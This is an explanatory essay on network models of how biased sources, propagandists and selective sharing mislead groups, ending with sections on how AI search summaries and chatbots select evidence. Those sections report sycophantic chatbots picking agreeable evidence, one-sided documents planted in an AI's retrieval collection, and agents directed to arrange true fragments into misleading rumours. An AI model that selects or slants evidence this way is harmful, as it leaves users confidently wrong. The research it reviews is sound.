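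The best evidence that effort falls comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They point out that programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis. If so, people are still investigating, but other programmers have lost access to what they find.

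Another objection is that AI can produce new evidence itself, contrary to the assumption that only human effort adds to X. AI already predicts protein structures and finds new mathematical results. It can also help a doctor turn notes on a difficult case into a published report, which raises the public value of the same effort (λ₂ in the model). Acemoglu and colleagues consider an AI that adds a fixed amount of precision to shared knowledge each period. Shared knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate personal advice still reduces it.

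Even a little new evidence from an AI can greatly improve accuracy. In the first table, people without an AI add about 2.9 units of precision to shared knowledge per period. If an AI with a precision of 6 added just 0.5 units of its own, the chance of getting both quantities right would rise from 54 to about 84 per cent, higher than in any case in the table. This seems to me the strongest objection to the model's pessimistic conclusion, at least in fields where AI can test its own ideas. But the evidence has to be sound. In Collins and colleagues' simulations, an AI that investigates for itself improves the average if it usually succeeds, but lowers it if it often fails and people don't check its answers.

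Another objection is that developers can retrain AI on verified data, so its quality need not fall as more people use it. This challenges the central assumption of Baumann and colleagues' model but doesn't affect the knowledge-collapse model, in which AI never loses accuracy. In one experiment in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, models that kept all past training data lost none of the rare words they started with, but old data can't show later changes in the world. Verification solves that problem only if it compares answers with the world as it is now, and someone has to pay for that comparison, which for a medical treatment may require another clinical trial.

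## How much damage does a persistently biased participant do, and does learning whom to trust repair it?

A persistently biased participant harms a group even when it doesn't discourage others from investigating, because no evidence makes it change its reports. If the group has to take those reports at face value, it can't settle on the truth for good. People who can adjust whom they trust do much better, but mainly when the bias is large enough to notice.

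### A drug company that never changes its mind

Holman and Bruner (2015), in *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, add a drug company to a network of doctors. The doctors choose between two drugs and share their results, as in the beta-distribution version of the bandit model. The company tests only its own drug, which is slightly worse, and reports to every doctor. Its results are too high by a fixed amount, the bias. For example, if the company's drug works 50 per cent of the time and the bias is 3 percentage points, the company reports an average success rate of 53 per cent, which is higher than the better drug's true rate of 51 per cent.

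Even if all the doctors start with true beliefs, their agreement can't last. While they all use the better drug, only the company reports on its own drug, so their estimate of that drug climbs towards 53 per cent. Once the estimate passes 51 per cent, some of them switch to the company's drug and start producing honest results about it. If k doctors are testing it, the average of all the reports in a round is:

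(.53 + .50 × k) / (1 + k)

This is below .51 only if k is more than 2. Once enough honest results bring the estimate down, the doctors return to the better drug. Honest reports about the company's drug then stop, and the estimate starts to climb again.

In the second half of Holman and Bruner's 2,000-round simulation, six doctors used the better drug 42 per cent of the time on the wheel network and 63 per cent of the time in the complete network. Extra links therefore helped here, contrary to the Zollman effect.

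The formula explains both figures fairly well. In the complete network, the estimate stays near 51 per cent when an average of two doctors are testing the company's drug, which leaves four of the six, or 67 per cent, using the better one. On the wheel, the hub hears every honest result and can keep using the better drug. Each of the five doctors on the rim hears only the hub, two neighbours and the company, so about two thirds of the rim has to test the company's drug to keep the estimate down, which leaves about 44 per cent of the group using the better one. Fewer doctors have to check the company's results when communication is better.

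If the doctors can't stop listening, a larger bias does more damage. With a bias of 8 points, more than seven doctors would have to test the company's drug in each round to bring the average below 51 per cent, which a group of six can't do. In Holman and Bruner's simulations with this bias, doctors who had to listen almost never used the better drug.

Their historical example is DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. By 1954, four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked, and the largest found that it increased miscarriages. Doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year in the 1960s, and American regulators did not advise against its use in pregnancy until 1971. Many doctors relied on the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a free handbook of information supplied by the manufacturers. In 1960 more than half of busy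 doctors consulted it daily, and until 1969 it listed DES as a treatment for threatened miscarriage without mentioning the evidence against it.

Holman and Bruner attribute the drug's long success to marketing because they find no other plausible explanation. That reasoning doesn't show how much the handbook contributed. Still, a reference work that most of a profession consults daily resembles an AI more than a single biased colleague does.

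### Learning to ignore the company

In a second version of the model, the doctors decide whom to trust. Each doctor has a bin of balls for every member of the network, including the company. A member's share of the doctor's balls is the weight, w, that the doctor gives to that member's results, so s successes in N trials count as only w × s successes in w × N trials. After each report, the number of balls in that member's bin changes:

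change in balls = Λ × (1.96 − |t|)

Here t is the difference between the reported success rate and the doctor's own estimate, measured in standard errors. Λ is a positive constant that sets the speed of learning, and 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. A member gains balls for a report that fits the doctor's beliefs and loses them for one that differs significantly.

With a bias of 8 points, doctors who adjust their trust in this way use the better drug 80 per cent of the time. Often they all end up giving the company almost no weight and one another roughly equal weight.

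The next table shows how well the rule detects different biases. It gives the average number of balls the company gains per report, as a percentage of an honest colleague's average. The figures are calculated from the rule, assuming the doctor's current estimate of the drug is correct.

| Company's bias | 50 trials per report | 100 trials | 500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 94% | 88% | 46% |
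| 8 points | 60% | 27% | loses balls |
| 15 points | loses balls | loses balls | loses balls |

The damage depends on the size of the bias and how much the doctors still trust the company. With 100 trials per report, multiplying the two gives about 2.6 for a bias of 3 points, a peak of about 3.4 at around 5 points, 2.2 at 8 points and zero at 15 points. A company that wants to mislead these doctors therefore does best with a bias small enough to pass for chance. In the simulations, too, the doctors were more likely to settle on the better drug when the bias was very large or each report covered more patients.

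The rule can also help the company. Suppose the company has already raised a doctor's estimate of its drug to 53 per cent. Its next report of 53 per cent matches that estimate, while an honest colleague's report of 50 per cent looks slightly wrong, so the company gains more trust than the colleague. Holman and Bruner found that a minority of doctors sometimes kept trusting the company for this reason.

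*Lying, more or less* (Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, 2020) shows a similar pattern in simulations of someone who estimates a coin's bias by watching tosses and listening to a liar's predictions. An outright liar, who is certain that the predictions are false, soon loses the listener's trust. A partial liar thinks only that they are more likely to be false than true, so some of them come true. The listener keeps trusting the partial liar and ends up with less accurate beliefs in the long run.

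### The price of distrusting everyone

People sometimes know what share of their sources is unreliable but not which ones. *Misinformation and higher-order evidence* (Ball, Koliousis and colleagues, 2024) studies this case in complete networks of 64 people who test a new option that works 50.1 per cent of the time. It distinguishes misinformants, who report random results as if they had tossed a fair coin, from disinformants, who report every success as a failure and every failure as a success.

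Trusting people in these simulations take every report at face value. Distrustful people discount every report according to the share of reliable people in the network, r, using Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence:

new credence = r × credence if the report is true + (1 − r) × credence if it is false

In the earlier example, someone with a credence of .50 hears of seven successes in ten trials, with e at .05. If they fully trusted the report, their credence would rise to .69. If they were certain it was false, and that some other number of successes had occurred, their credence would fall to about .47. With r at .75, their new credence is therefore about .64.

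With no unreliable people, 97.8 per cent of groups settled on the truth. The table shows how often groups with unreliable members did so, counting only groups that reached agreement within 20,000 rounds.

| Unreliable members | Misinformants, trusting group | Misinformants, distrustful group | Disinformants, trusting group | Disinformants, distrustful group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 97.2% | 97.4% | 87.2% | 97.6% |
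| 50% | 86.2% | 97.7% | 39.8% | 98.4% |
| 75% | 70.0% | 96.9% | 1.8% | 93.8% |

Random reports do much less harm than reversed ones because they don't favour either answer in the long run. Distrust probably helps against random reports for the same reason that stubbornness can help in the bandit model. Both make people change their beliefs in smaller steps.

Distrust also slows groups down. When three quarters of the members were misinformants, the median trusting group that found the truth needed 847 rounds, and the median distrustful group needed 1,315. By the end, 43 of the 500 distrustful groups had reached no agreement, compared with 2 of the trusting ones.

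Ball and colleagues conclude that distrustful groups are typically slower than trusting ones, but their figures only partly support this. With fewer misinformants, the median times were close, and distrustful groups had a lower mean time because a few trusting groups took extremely long. When a quarter or half of the members were disinformants, distrustful groups had both a lower median and a lower mean.

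The success of distrust against disinformants is hard to explain. When half of the members reverse their results, true and false reports cancel out on average, and discounting them all equally doesn't change that. People relying only on their own 64 trials per round would need about 9,000 rounds to go from a credence of .50 to .99, but the successful distrustful groups took an average of 808. Some feature of the simulation that Ball and colleagues don't describe is presumably helping them, so these figures are weak evidence that general distrust can defeat deliberate deception.

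### A few unreliable sources with a large audience

Ball and colleagues also ran a simulation with trusting people in a network of 1,005 members, taken from real emails at a European research institution. When the ten best-connected members were disinformants, the median time for the average credence to reach .7 rose from 1,250 to 2,000 rounds. The median was also 2,000 rounds when about 250 members, a quarter of the network, were chosen at random to be misinformants.

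Part of this effect comes from the kind of error, not the members' positions, since ten misinformants in the same positions raised the time only to 1,500 rounds. The random misinformants also did more damage later, when the average credence was approaching .9. Ball and colleagues ran each setting only ten times and describe the comparison as preliminary.

*Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2026) studies a manipulator who tries to look honest. Fifty members talk about how honest each of them is, and their true honesty ranges from 0 to 100 per cent. Members judge one another by how many honest and dishonest statements they think each has made. Someone with three apparently honest statements and one apparent lie has a reputation of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or .67. Each lie has a 10 per cent chance of producing a visible sign, such as a blush.

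The manipulator always lies. It praises itself to groups of respected members and privately flatters dishonest members, who praise it in return. Ordinary members prefer to talk to and about people they already know. In a small-world network, which consists of close groups with a few links between them, this preference concentrates attention on the manipulator. Its reputation often rises above .95, while a completely dishonest member without this strategy typically reaches about .4.

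When ordinary members choose topics at random, the manipulator's reputation falls to about 0.1 in small-world and dense networks. The manipulator still has as many conversations, but the others spend more time learning about one another, so they know better whom to believe. In small-world networks, random choice helps even if only a quarter of the members do it, and those members benefit most.

Kainz and colleagues conclude that people could resist misinformation by paying attention to a wider range of topics. But every topic in their simulation is a member's reputation, so a new topic always provides information about another source. Reading about football as well as vaccines would not have the same effect. The manipulator's lies also produce visible signs, while an AI biased towards one answer by its training data may sound the same whether it is right or wrong.

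### Trust based on what turns out to be true

The doctors in the drug model judge a source by how well its reports fit what they already believe. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) contrasts this belief-based trust with outcome-based trust. The developers of a pregnancy test, for example, can check its results against who later turns out to be pregnant.

With belief-based trust, an honest source can lose credibility for correcting a mistake. Suppose a listener is 80 per cent sure that a treatment is safe, and an unfamiliar source that the listener considers about 67 per cent reliable says it isn't. In the model that Hahn and colleagues use, the listener's confidence that the treatment is safe falls to about 67 per cent, and the source's estimated reliability falls to 58 per cent. These drops are the same whether or not the treatment is safe.

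In their simulations, people who adjusted their trust in this way were about as accurate as people who assumed that every source was right 66 per cent of the time. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) reports that adjusting trust also fails when the evidence is right only a third of the time. People in the model can conclude that such evidence points the wrong way, but they cannot discover this without prior knowledge, and on average their beliefs move towards the false answer.

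Finding out whether claims were true provides that missing knowledge. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2026) uses judgments from 376 people, who estimated how likely each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims was to be true. In each round of the simulation, everyone picks a claim at random and draws the name of someone to consult from an urn. After the simulation reveals whether the claim is true, the person who asked adds a ball to the urn. The ball carries the consulted person's name if that person's estimate was closer to the truth than the asker's, and the asker's own name otherwise.

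Nobody starts with a reputation, but people increasingly consult those who are usually right. In a typical run, the correlation between how often people were consulted and how many claims they judged correctly reached about .81 after 1,000 rounds. The group identified its best members faster and more accurately when everyone drew from a shared urn that combined all their experiences.

Douven and Kriegeskorte also report that consulting others made people's answers more accurate. But their simulation reveals the truth and then gives each person the better of two estimates, their own or the consulted person's, so consulting someone can never make the score worse. The simulation shows that people can learn whom to consult, but not how much they would gain if they had to choose between the two answers before knowing which was right.

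Slight biases also take longer to correct when people learn from outcomes. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a system that learns from many evaluators, some of them biased. It proves that if truthful evaluators' average error is smaller than biased evaluators' by at least a margin γ, the ratio of biased to truthful influence is multiplied by at most e^(−ηγ) each round, where η is the learning rate. Suppose biased evaluators start with nine times as much influence and η is 0.1. With a margin of 0.5, the biased evaluators' influence falls to the level of the truthful evaluators' within about 44 rounds. With a margin of 0.01, this can take about 2,200 rounds.

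### An AI with a slight lean

Suppose an AI takes the drug company's place, with a bias of 3 points that it cannot correct. A doctor who consults only this AI can add one honest batch of results for each of its reports. If the batches are of equal size, the worse drug appears to work 51.5 per cent of the time, so the doctor never stops using it. Doctors who share their results can do better. Even if the AI's reports cover ten times as many patients as each doctor's, a community that shares everything needs just over twenty doctors testing the worse drug in each round to outweigh the AI's bias. That is only 2 per cent of a profession of a thousand, but a doctor who hears only from the AI and three colleagues would never receive enough honest results.

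A biased AI with a large audience does the most harm when its users consult it privately and stop comparing their own results. Asking other users what they think is not enough, because the AI may have misled them all in the same direction.

A smaller bias also takes more experience to detect. Under the trust rule in the drug model, a source with a bias of 3 points stops gaining trust only when each report covers about 1,050 trials, and a source with a bias of 1 point only when each covers about 9,400. Few individuals see that many comparable cases, but the users of a popular AI do collectively. A hospital network that recorded the AI's recommendations and patients' outcomes could find a bias that no single doctor would notice. The shared urn in Douven and Kriegeskorte's model does something similar for people's reputations.

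Such a record would have to be specific to the topic. An AI that is better than most people at general knowledge would quickly fill the shared urn with its name. Its success with geography and sport would then lead people to trust it on a disputed medical question, even if it leaned towards the wrong answer there. Some disputed questions, such as those about a single past event, may never provide a series of outcomes to learn from.

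People also have to use a source to assess it. In the model from *How trust networks shape students' opinions* (2025), students try to learn how proficient an AI assistant is. Those who avoid it settle on an estimate that depends partly on their initial opinion, whatever the assistant's real proficiency.

Judging people by how confident they seem is a poor substitute for judging them by their results. In *Learning Whom to Trust*, Bontemps and Banerjee (2026) simulate people who learn from rewards and give more weight to choices that others seem to have made confidently. Moderate social influence helps the group correct mistakes, while strong influence can lock it into a wrong consensus. Once social influence passes a threshold, a chance imbalance in people's choices starts to grow. The threshold is inversely proportional to how confident people appear when they have no reason to prefer either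 option, so doubling that confidence halves the threshold. An AI that sounds equally sure with and without good evidence could plausibly lower the threshold too, although the model doesn't include one.

Even users who discover a bias need another source to rely on. The weights in the drug model are shares of a fixed total, so the company can lose influence only if other members gain it. Someone who replaces one AI with another built from the same data may not gain an independent source. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by researchers at Google, proposes technical systems for tracing where information comes from, along with AI answers that people can test and, if false, disprove. Tracing would help users see when two answers rest on the same evidence.

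If testing reveals the exact size of an AI's bias, users can do better by correcting for it than by distrusting the AI. Doctors who knew that its reports were 3 points too high could subtract 3 points and use all of its data. But they would need to keep measuring the bias, since a new version might be biased by a different amount or in the opposite direction.

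## How can a participant mislead a group by sharing only genuine results?

Subtracting a known bias doesn't correct for a participant that shares results selectively, because each of its reports is accurate. Weatherall and colleagues built their propaganda model to find out how badly selective sharing can mislead people who reason well.

### A propagandist who never lies

In December 1953, the heads of American tobacco companies agreed to respond to the evidence against smoking with their own science. The following year, the research committee they set up sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised studies favourable to the industry. Weatherall and colleagues call this strategy selective sharing.

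The scientists in the model are the honest inquirers of the ordinary bandit model, and B is the better option. The policy makers start sceptical, with credences in B between 0 and .5, and each listens to some of the scientists. In every round, the propagandist looks through all the scientists' results and sends all those that favour A to every policy maker. The policy makers apply the usual update formula to everything they hear. The propagandist never speaks to the scientists, so it does not affect their conclusions.

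Suppose e is .05 and 20 scientists each run ten trials of B. About 26 per cent of such studies have fewer than five successes, so the propagandist can expect about five of them. If three have four successes and two have three, together they contain 14 more failures than successes, which multiplies the odds on B by about .06. A policy maker who also hears ten typical studies directly sees 10 more successes than failures in them, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The table shows where a policy maker who starts at .25 ends up after one round.

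| What the policy maker hears | Successes minus failures | New credence in B |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 studies, no propagandist | +20 | .95 |
| Ten studies, no propagandist | +10 | .71 |
| All 20 studies and the propagandist | +6 | .53 |
| Ten studies and the propagandist | −4 | .13 |
| Only the propagandist | −14 | .02 |

If every round went like this, the policy maker who hears from both ten studies and the propagandist would have a credence of .06 after two rounds and about .0005 after eight. Nobody has invented or altered a result, and the scientists have meanwhile moved towards the truth.

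Weatherall and colleagues simulated communities of 4 to 50 scientists, with studies of 1 to 1,000 trials and success rates for B from 51 to 70 per cent. They ran each setting 1,000 times and excluded the runs in which the scientists themselves reached the wrong answer, never more than a tenth of the total. Over a wide range of settings, policy makers had accurate beliefs when there was no propagandist but were nearly certain of the falsehood when there was one.

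### What decides the tug of war

Weatherall and colleagues describe the process as a tug of war and approximate its average course with a simple formula:

next credence = Y(propagandist) × Y(scientists) × current credence

The scientists' factor is always above 1, and the propagandist's is always below 1. If their product is below 1, the propagandist outweighs the scientists. This calculation is exact when done in odds. In the example, the scientists' factor is 7.4 and the propagandist's is .06, so the product is about .45.

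Consulting more scientists strengthens the honest evidence but not the propagandist's selection. In the example, a policy maker has to hear more than 14 of the 20 studies directly before the honest evidence outweighs that selection. A larger difference between the options also helps, because it leaves the propagandist with fewer misleading results to share. If B succeeds 70 per cent of the time, only about one ten-trial study in 20 comes out against it.

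Adding scientists can make policy makers' beliefs less accurate, because a larger field produces more studies that point the wrong way as well as more evidence for the truth. With 100 scientists, the propagandist would have about 26 of these misleading studies to share in each round, while a busy policy maker might still hear about only ten studies directly from scientists.

Larger studies are the better defence. About 13 per cent of 100-trial studies mislead, and each carries more weight than a misleading ten-trial study. Whether studies have ten trials or a hundred, the misleading ones among 20 studies together contain about 16 more failures than successes on average. But ten typical studies heard directly contain 10 more successes than failures if they have ten trials each, and 100 more if they have a hundred. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of 1,000-trial studies mislead, so a propagandist would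 usually have nothing to share. Larger studies help less on very hard questions, where even 1,000-trial studies often mislead.

A propagandist can also mislead a policy maker more when scientists take longer to agree. Suppose all 20 scientists are testing B and start at .50. In a complete network, each sees about 20 more successes than failures per round, so they pass .99 within two rounds, and the policy maker in the example is then at .06. In a cycle, each scientist sees only three studies per round and needs about eight rounds to pass .99, by which time the policy maker is at .0005. Slow communication protects scientists from settling on the wrong answer, but it also gives the propagandist more time to mislead everyone else.

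The opposite holds when the scientists influence policy makers more than the misleading participant does. In simulations where B succeeded 70 per cent of the time and each study had 20 trials, policy makers did better with the slower cycle network, because they had longer to learn from the scientists. With a success rate of 55 per cent and five trials per study, they did better with the complete network.

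### Publishing only the useful studies

The tobacco industry also paid for research and published only the results that helped it. Weatherall and colleagues call this biased production. The propagandist in this version tests B exactly as an honest scientist would, then withholds every study that favours B.

The damage depends heavily on how the propagandist divides the trials into studies. The next table assumes that B succeeds 55 per cent of the time and that the propagandist can run 1,000 trials. The last column gives the average number of fully reported trials needed to cancel out the published studies.

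| Trials per study | Studies run | Studies published | Failures minus successes published | Honest trials needed to cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 450 | 450 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 100 | 26 | 79 | 790 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 | 8 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 1 | almost never | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With one trial per study, the propagandist publishes 450 failures and no successes, enough to outweigh honest research with four times the budget. Nobody would take a one-patient study seriously, but many fields publish small studies, and researchers under pressure to publish often have reason to run them. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend funding a few large studies instead of many small ones, or having scientists combine small studies before publication. An AI that runs analyses automatically would make the propagandist's method easier, since it could try a thousand small subsets of a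 dataset in an afternoon.

Even so, sharing other people's results is often the better strategy for a propagandist. A large community working on a hard problem produces plenty of misleading studies by itself. Sharing them costs little, and they come from independent scientists whom nobody suspects of working for the industry.

### The journalist who balances two sides

Someone who chooses which results to share can slow people's progress without wanting to mislead anyone. From 1949 to 1987, American regulators required broadcasters to cover controversial topics in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving different views roughly equal time. To model this, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who is the policy makers' only source. In each round the journalist shares one randomly chosen result that favours B and one that favours A, reusing an old result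 if there is no new one.

Policy makers still moved towards the truth, because studies that favour the better option are slightly stronger on average, but they moved much more slowly. In the running example, a typical study in favour of B has about 3.6 more successes than failures, and a typical study against it has about 3.0 more failures than successes. A balanced pair therefore adds only about .5 in B's favour, while two studies chosen at random add 2. To get from .25 to .99, a policy maker would need about 54 rounds of balanced reporting, 14 rounds of two random studies, or 2 rounds of hearing everything. In the simulations, balanced reporting never led to better beliefs among policy makers than random or complete reporting.

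### Choosing researchers, causes and topics

A company can also influence who produces the results without changing the results themselves. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors believed that these heartbeats set off most heart attacks, but they disagreed about how to test the drugs. A group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth, Robert Winkle and others measured whether the heartbeats became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

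Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker method. Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with industry, so the companies had not needed to corrupt him. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. The quick method gradually became standard, even among researchers with no industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had already killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

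Holman and Bruner reproduce this in a bandit model of 20 researchers. Giving no treatment succeeds 50 per cent of the time and giving the drug succeeds 45 per cent of the time, but each researcher's method somewhat overstates or understates how well each option works. Industry pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by at least 3 percentage points. Researchers occasionally leave, and newcomers tend to learn their methods from the most productive researchers. Funding therefore produces more results that favour the drug and, over time, more researchers whose methods favour it.

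Even modest industry funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better option. It had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because industry then had no differences in method to select for. An independent funder that rewards productivity can make the community even less likely to settle on the better option, because it counts industry-funded trials. A search engine or AI assistant that favours the most prolific or most cited researchers could plausibly have the same effect.

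In a related technique called industrial distraction, a company promotes sound research on a different cause of the harm. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work, as Weatherall and colleagues note, convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. Coca-Cola has funded and publicised research on exercise and body weight.

True information about one cause can lower a rational person's confidence in another. Suppose lung disease has increased in a town, and smoking, asbestos or both must be responsible. Someone who initially gave each an independent 50 per cent chance of doing harm there should now give smoking about 67 per cent. If they then learn that asbestos is doing harm, their estimate for smoking should fall back to 50 per cent, because the increase no longer needs another explanation. This inference is correct, but the person ends up with a distorted picture if they hear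 all the evidence about asbestos and little of the equally good evidence about smoking.

Irrelevant information can do harm by crowding out relevant information. In *Flooding the Zone*, Hahn, Assaad and Schöppl (2025) simulate ten people who each have four neighbours and pass on one randomly chosen item per round. There are ten relevant items and up to 90 irrelevant ones. Everyone reasons perfectly and gives the irrelevant items no weight, yet the time until everyone has all ten relevant items grows linearly with the number of irrelevant ones. Adding irrelevant items has the same effect as making people talk less often.

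Everyone eventually gets the relevant items, so flooding is most harmful when there is a deadline, such as an election. When Hahn and colleagues stopped the simulation after 50 rounds, groups with more irrelevant items had less accurate beliefs and disagreed more. The same flood did more harm in larger networks and less in denser ones. People can limit the harm by choosing more carefully what to pass on. An AI could do this for them, but the group would then depend on how the AI selects items.

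### When an AI does the selecting

The propagandist in the model already reaches every policy maker, so a bigger audience would not make any one of them easier to mislead. The amount of evidence people get from elsewhere matters more. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on ordinary search results about half as often when Google showed an AI summary. They clicked on the summary's sources in only 1 per cent of visits. Such users are close to the bottom row of the first table, where a policy maker hears only what the selector passes on. Relying on a selector is harmless if the selection is fair, so it is important to know how AI systems select.

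Huang and colleagues ran 11,000 real search queries through several systems. The 100 websites that a search-enabled GPT model cited most often overlapped by only about a quarter with those in ordinary Google results. In Google's AI summaries, coverage of sources with a negative tone was 13.8 percentage points below the average for the sources cited alongside them, and coverage of social media and forums was 22.1 points below it. The summaries also used about 60 per cent fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", than a GPT model answering without a search.

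These figures show that the systems select, but not that this makes people's beliefs less accurate. Forum posts may deserve less weight, and the measure doesn't show whether an omitted passage was redundant. Missing negative sources would matter most in a case like the heart drugs, where the important news was bad. *Answer Bubbles* didn't measure whether the omissions favoured one side of a dispute.

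Another audit, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), reports that AI search engines are significantly less likely than traditional search to retrieve pages from educational and government institutions, and that they retrieve more from websites owned by Google. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries written by people. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high for the AI. A summary that turns a finding about some patients into a claim about patients in general leaves out information a doctor needs. The models in that comparison are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

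An AI that summarises faithfully can also pass on a selection that someone else has made. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added documents arguing for one side of a public controversy to the collection that an AI searches before it answers. Human reviewers checked a sample of these documents and judged every one to be factually supported. Yang and colleagues then scored the answers to 210 questions on a scale from −1, if all opposed the proposal at issue, to +1, if all supported it.

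When the added documents made up about 6 per cent of the material on a topic, the average score was .12 with supporting documents and −.13 with opposing ones. At about 19 per cent, the scores were .37 and −.33. Four models from other companies also leaned towards the side the added documents favoured. Instructing the AI to weigh both sides equally made only a modest difference, because the instruction didn't provide the missing evidence. Combining the instruction with two documents from each side and one neutral document brought both scores to about .02.

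Yang and colleagues tested questions that have no generally accepted answer, where balance is a reasonable aim. If a developer applied the same rule to whether smoking causes cancer, the AI would mislead people in the same way as a journalist who gives both sides equal coverage. A better rule for factual questions would be to represent studies in proportion to the evidence they contain, but the AI would first have to judge which kind of question it was answering.

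Unlike a pamphlet sent to 200,000 people, an AI can also choose which results to share based on the person it is talking to. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, partly because people rate agreeable answers highly during training. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested how this affects learning. In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule about sequences of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Each person made three guesses and saw another sequence from a chatbot between guesses.

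29.5 per cent of people found the rule when the new sequences came from a random list of even numbers, compared with 8.4 per cent when the chatbot chose sequences that fitted both the rule and the person's guess. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12, which is a genuine example of the rule but can't show that the guess is wrong. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot that had no instructions about which sequences to choose, 5.9 per cent found the rule, and people's confidence rose about as much as with a chatbot told to be agreeable.

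Among people shown sequences chosen to contradict their guesses, 14.1 per cent found the rule, also well below the rate for the random list. The random sequences, which took no account of what the person believed, worked best in this experiment. But the task was short and artificial, and the chatbot made up its examples, whereas a chatbot that discusses medicine has to find real studies.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates longer conversations. A user starts undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round she states one of them, choosing each with a probability equal to her current credence in it. The chatbot then receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of favouring the truth, and reports one. In one version of the model, the chatbot must report evidence accurately,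 but it sometimes picks the piece that best supports the claim she has just stated.

If the chatbot always picks this way, it supports the user's claim 64 per cent of the time when the claim is false and 84 per cent of the time when it is true. It can truthfully support the false claim unless both pieces of evidence favour the truth. If she takes each report as a fair sample and her credence in the truth is below about .29, she states the false claim so often that the average report moves her further from the truth. Three more misleading reports than accurate ones are enough to take her from .50 to below that level.

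Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each setting. Users became at least 99 per cent confident of the falsehood significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when the chatbot selected in this way only a tenth of the time. Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduced the problem but did not remove it.

All these AI systems select because of how they search, summarise or respond to users. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate selection in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. In their experiment, AI agents arranged truthful fragments of news to suggest rumours that the fragments did not establish, and other AI agents judged whether the rumours were true. Twelve of the fourteen judging models accepted more than 65 per cent of the rumours. The researchers chose the rumours and designed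 the system to promote them, so the experiment shows that an AI can mislead in this way when people direct it to, but not that it would do so for a goal of its own.

### What a listener can infer from selected evidence

One objection to Weatherall and colleagues' model is that it counts some evidence twice. A policy maker may hear about an unfavourable study from both the scientist who ran it and the propagandist, and treat the two reports as separate studies. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic, since repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they ran the simulations without double counting, the results were qualitatively similar, but the propagandist had less influence, especially over policy makers who listened to many scientists.

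In the running example, this change alters who wins. A policy maker who hears ten of the 20 studies directly has probably already heard about half of the propagandist's five. If only the others count as new, the total moves from −4 to about +3, and the policy maker's belief rises from .25 to about .38 instead of falling to .13. The propagandist then wins only against people who hear eight or fewer of the studies directly. So selection can mislead without repetition, but repetition makes it much more powerful. An AI would have this effect if it described one study in several answers without making clear that it was the same study.

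Policy makers in the model also never suspect that anyone has selected the evidence. Suppose one of them knows that 20 scientists tested B and that the propagandist passes on every unfavourable result. If she hears five such results, she can infer that the other 15 studies were neutral or favourable. If B were the worse option, about ten of the 20 should have come out against it, so each missing study multiplies the odds that B is better by about 1.49. Together, the 15 missing studies multiply those odds by nearly 400, which outweighs the factor of .06 from the five reports. If she hears only from the propagandist, her confidence that B is better would then rise from .25 to about .89, instead of falling to .02.

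This correction depends on knowing how many studies there were. If the policy maker thought there had been only eight, they would infer that three were missing, and their credence would fall to about .06. The reports start to count in B's favour only if there were at least 13 studies. Registers of medical trials help to establish the number because they record studies before anyone knows the results. An AI research assistant could likewise report how many relevant studies it found, how many it left out, and what rule it used to choose.

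Without such a record, a listener may still notice that a source reports only one side. Five fairly chosen studies would all come out against B only about once in 800 times if B is better, and only about 3 per cent of the time even if B is worse. A cleverer selector would include a few studies that favour B to look fair, just as the drug company did best with a bias small enough to pass for chance.

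A user who knows that an agreeable chatbot selects its evidence should also change her beliefs more when it disagrees with her than when it agrees. Suppose the user in Chandra and colleagues' model knows that the chatbot always picks the evidence that best supports her stated view. If she states the false claim and it agrees, her odds on the truth should fall by about a quarter, whereas a fair report would have lowered them by a third. If it disagrees, both pieces of evidence must have favoured the truth, so her odds should more than double.

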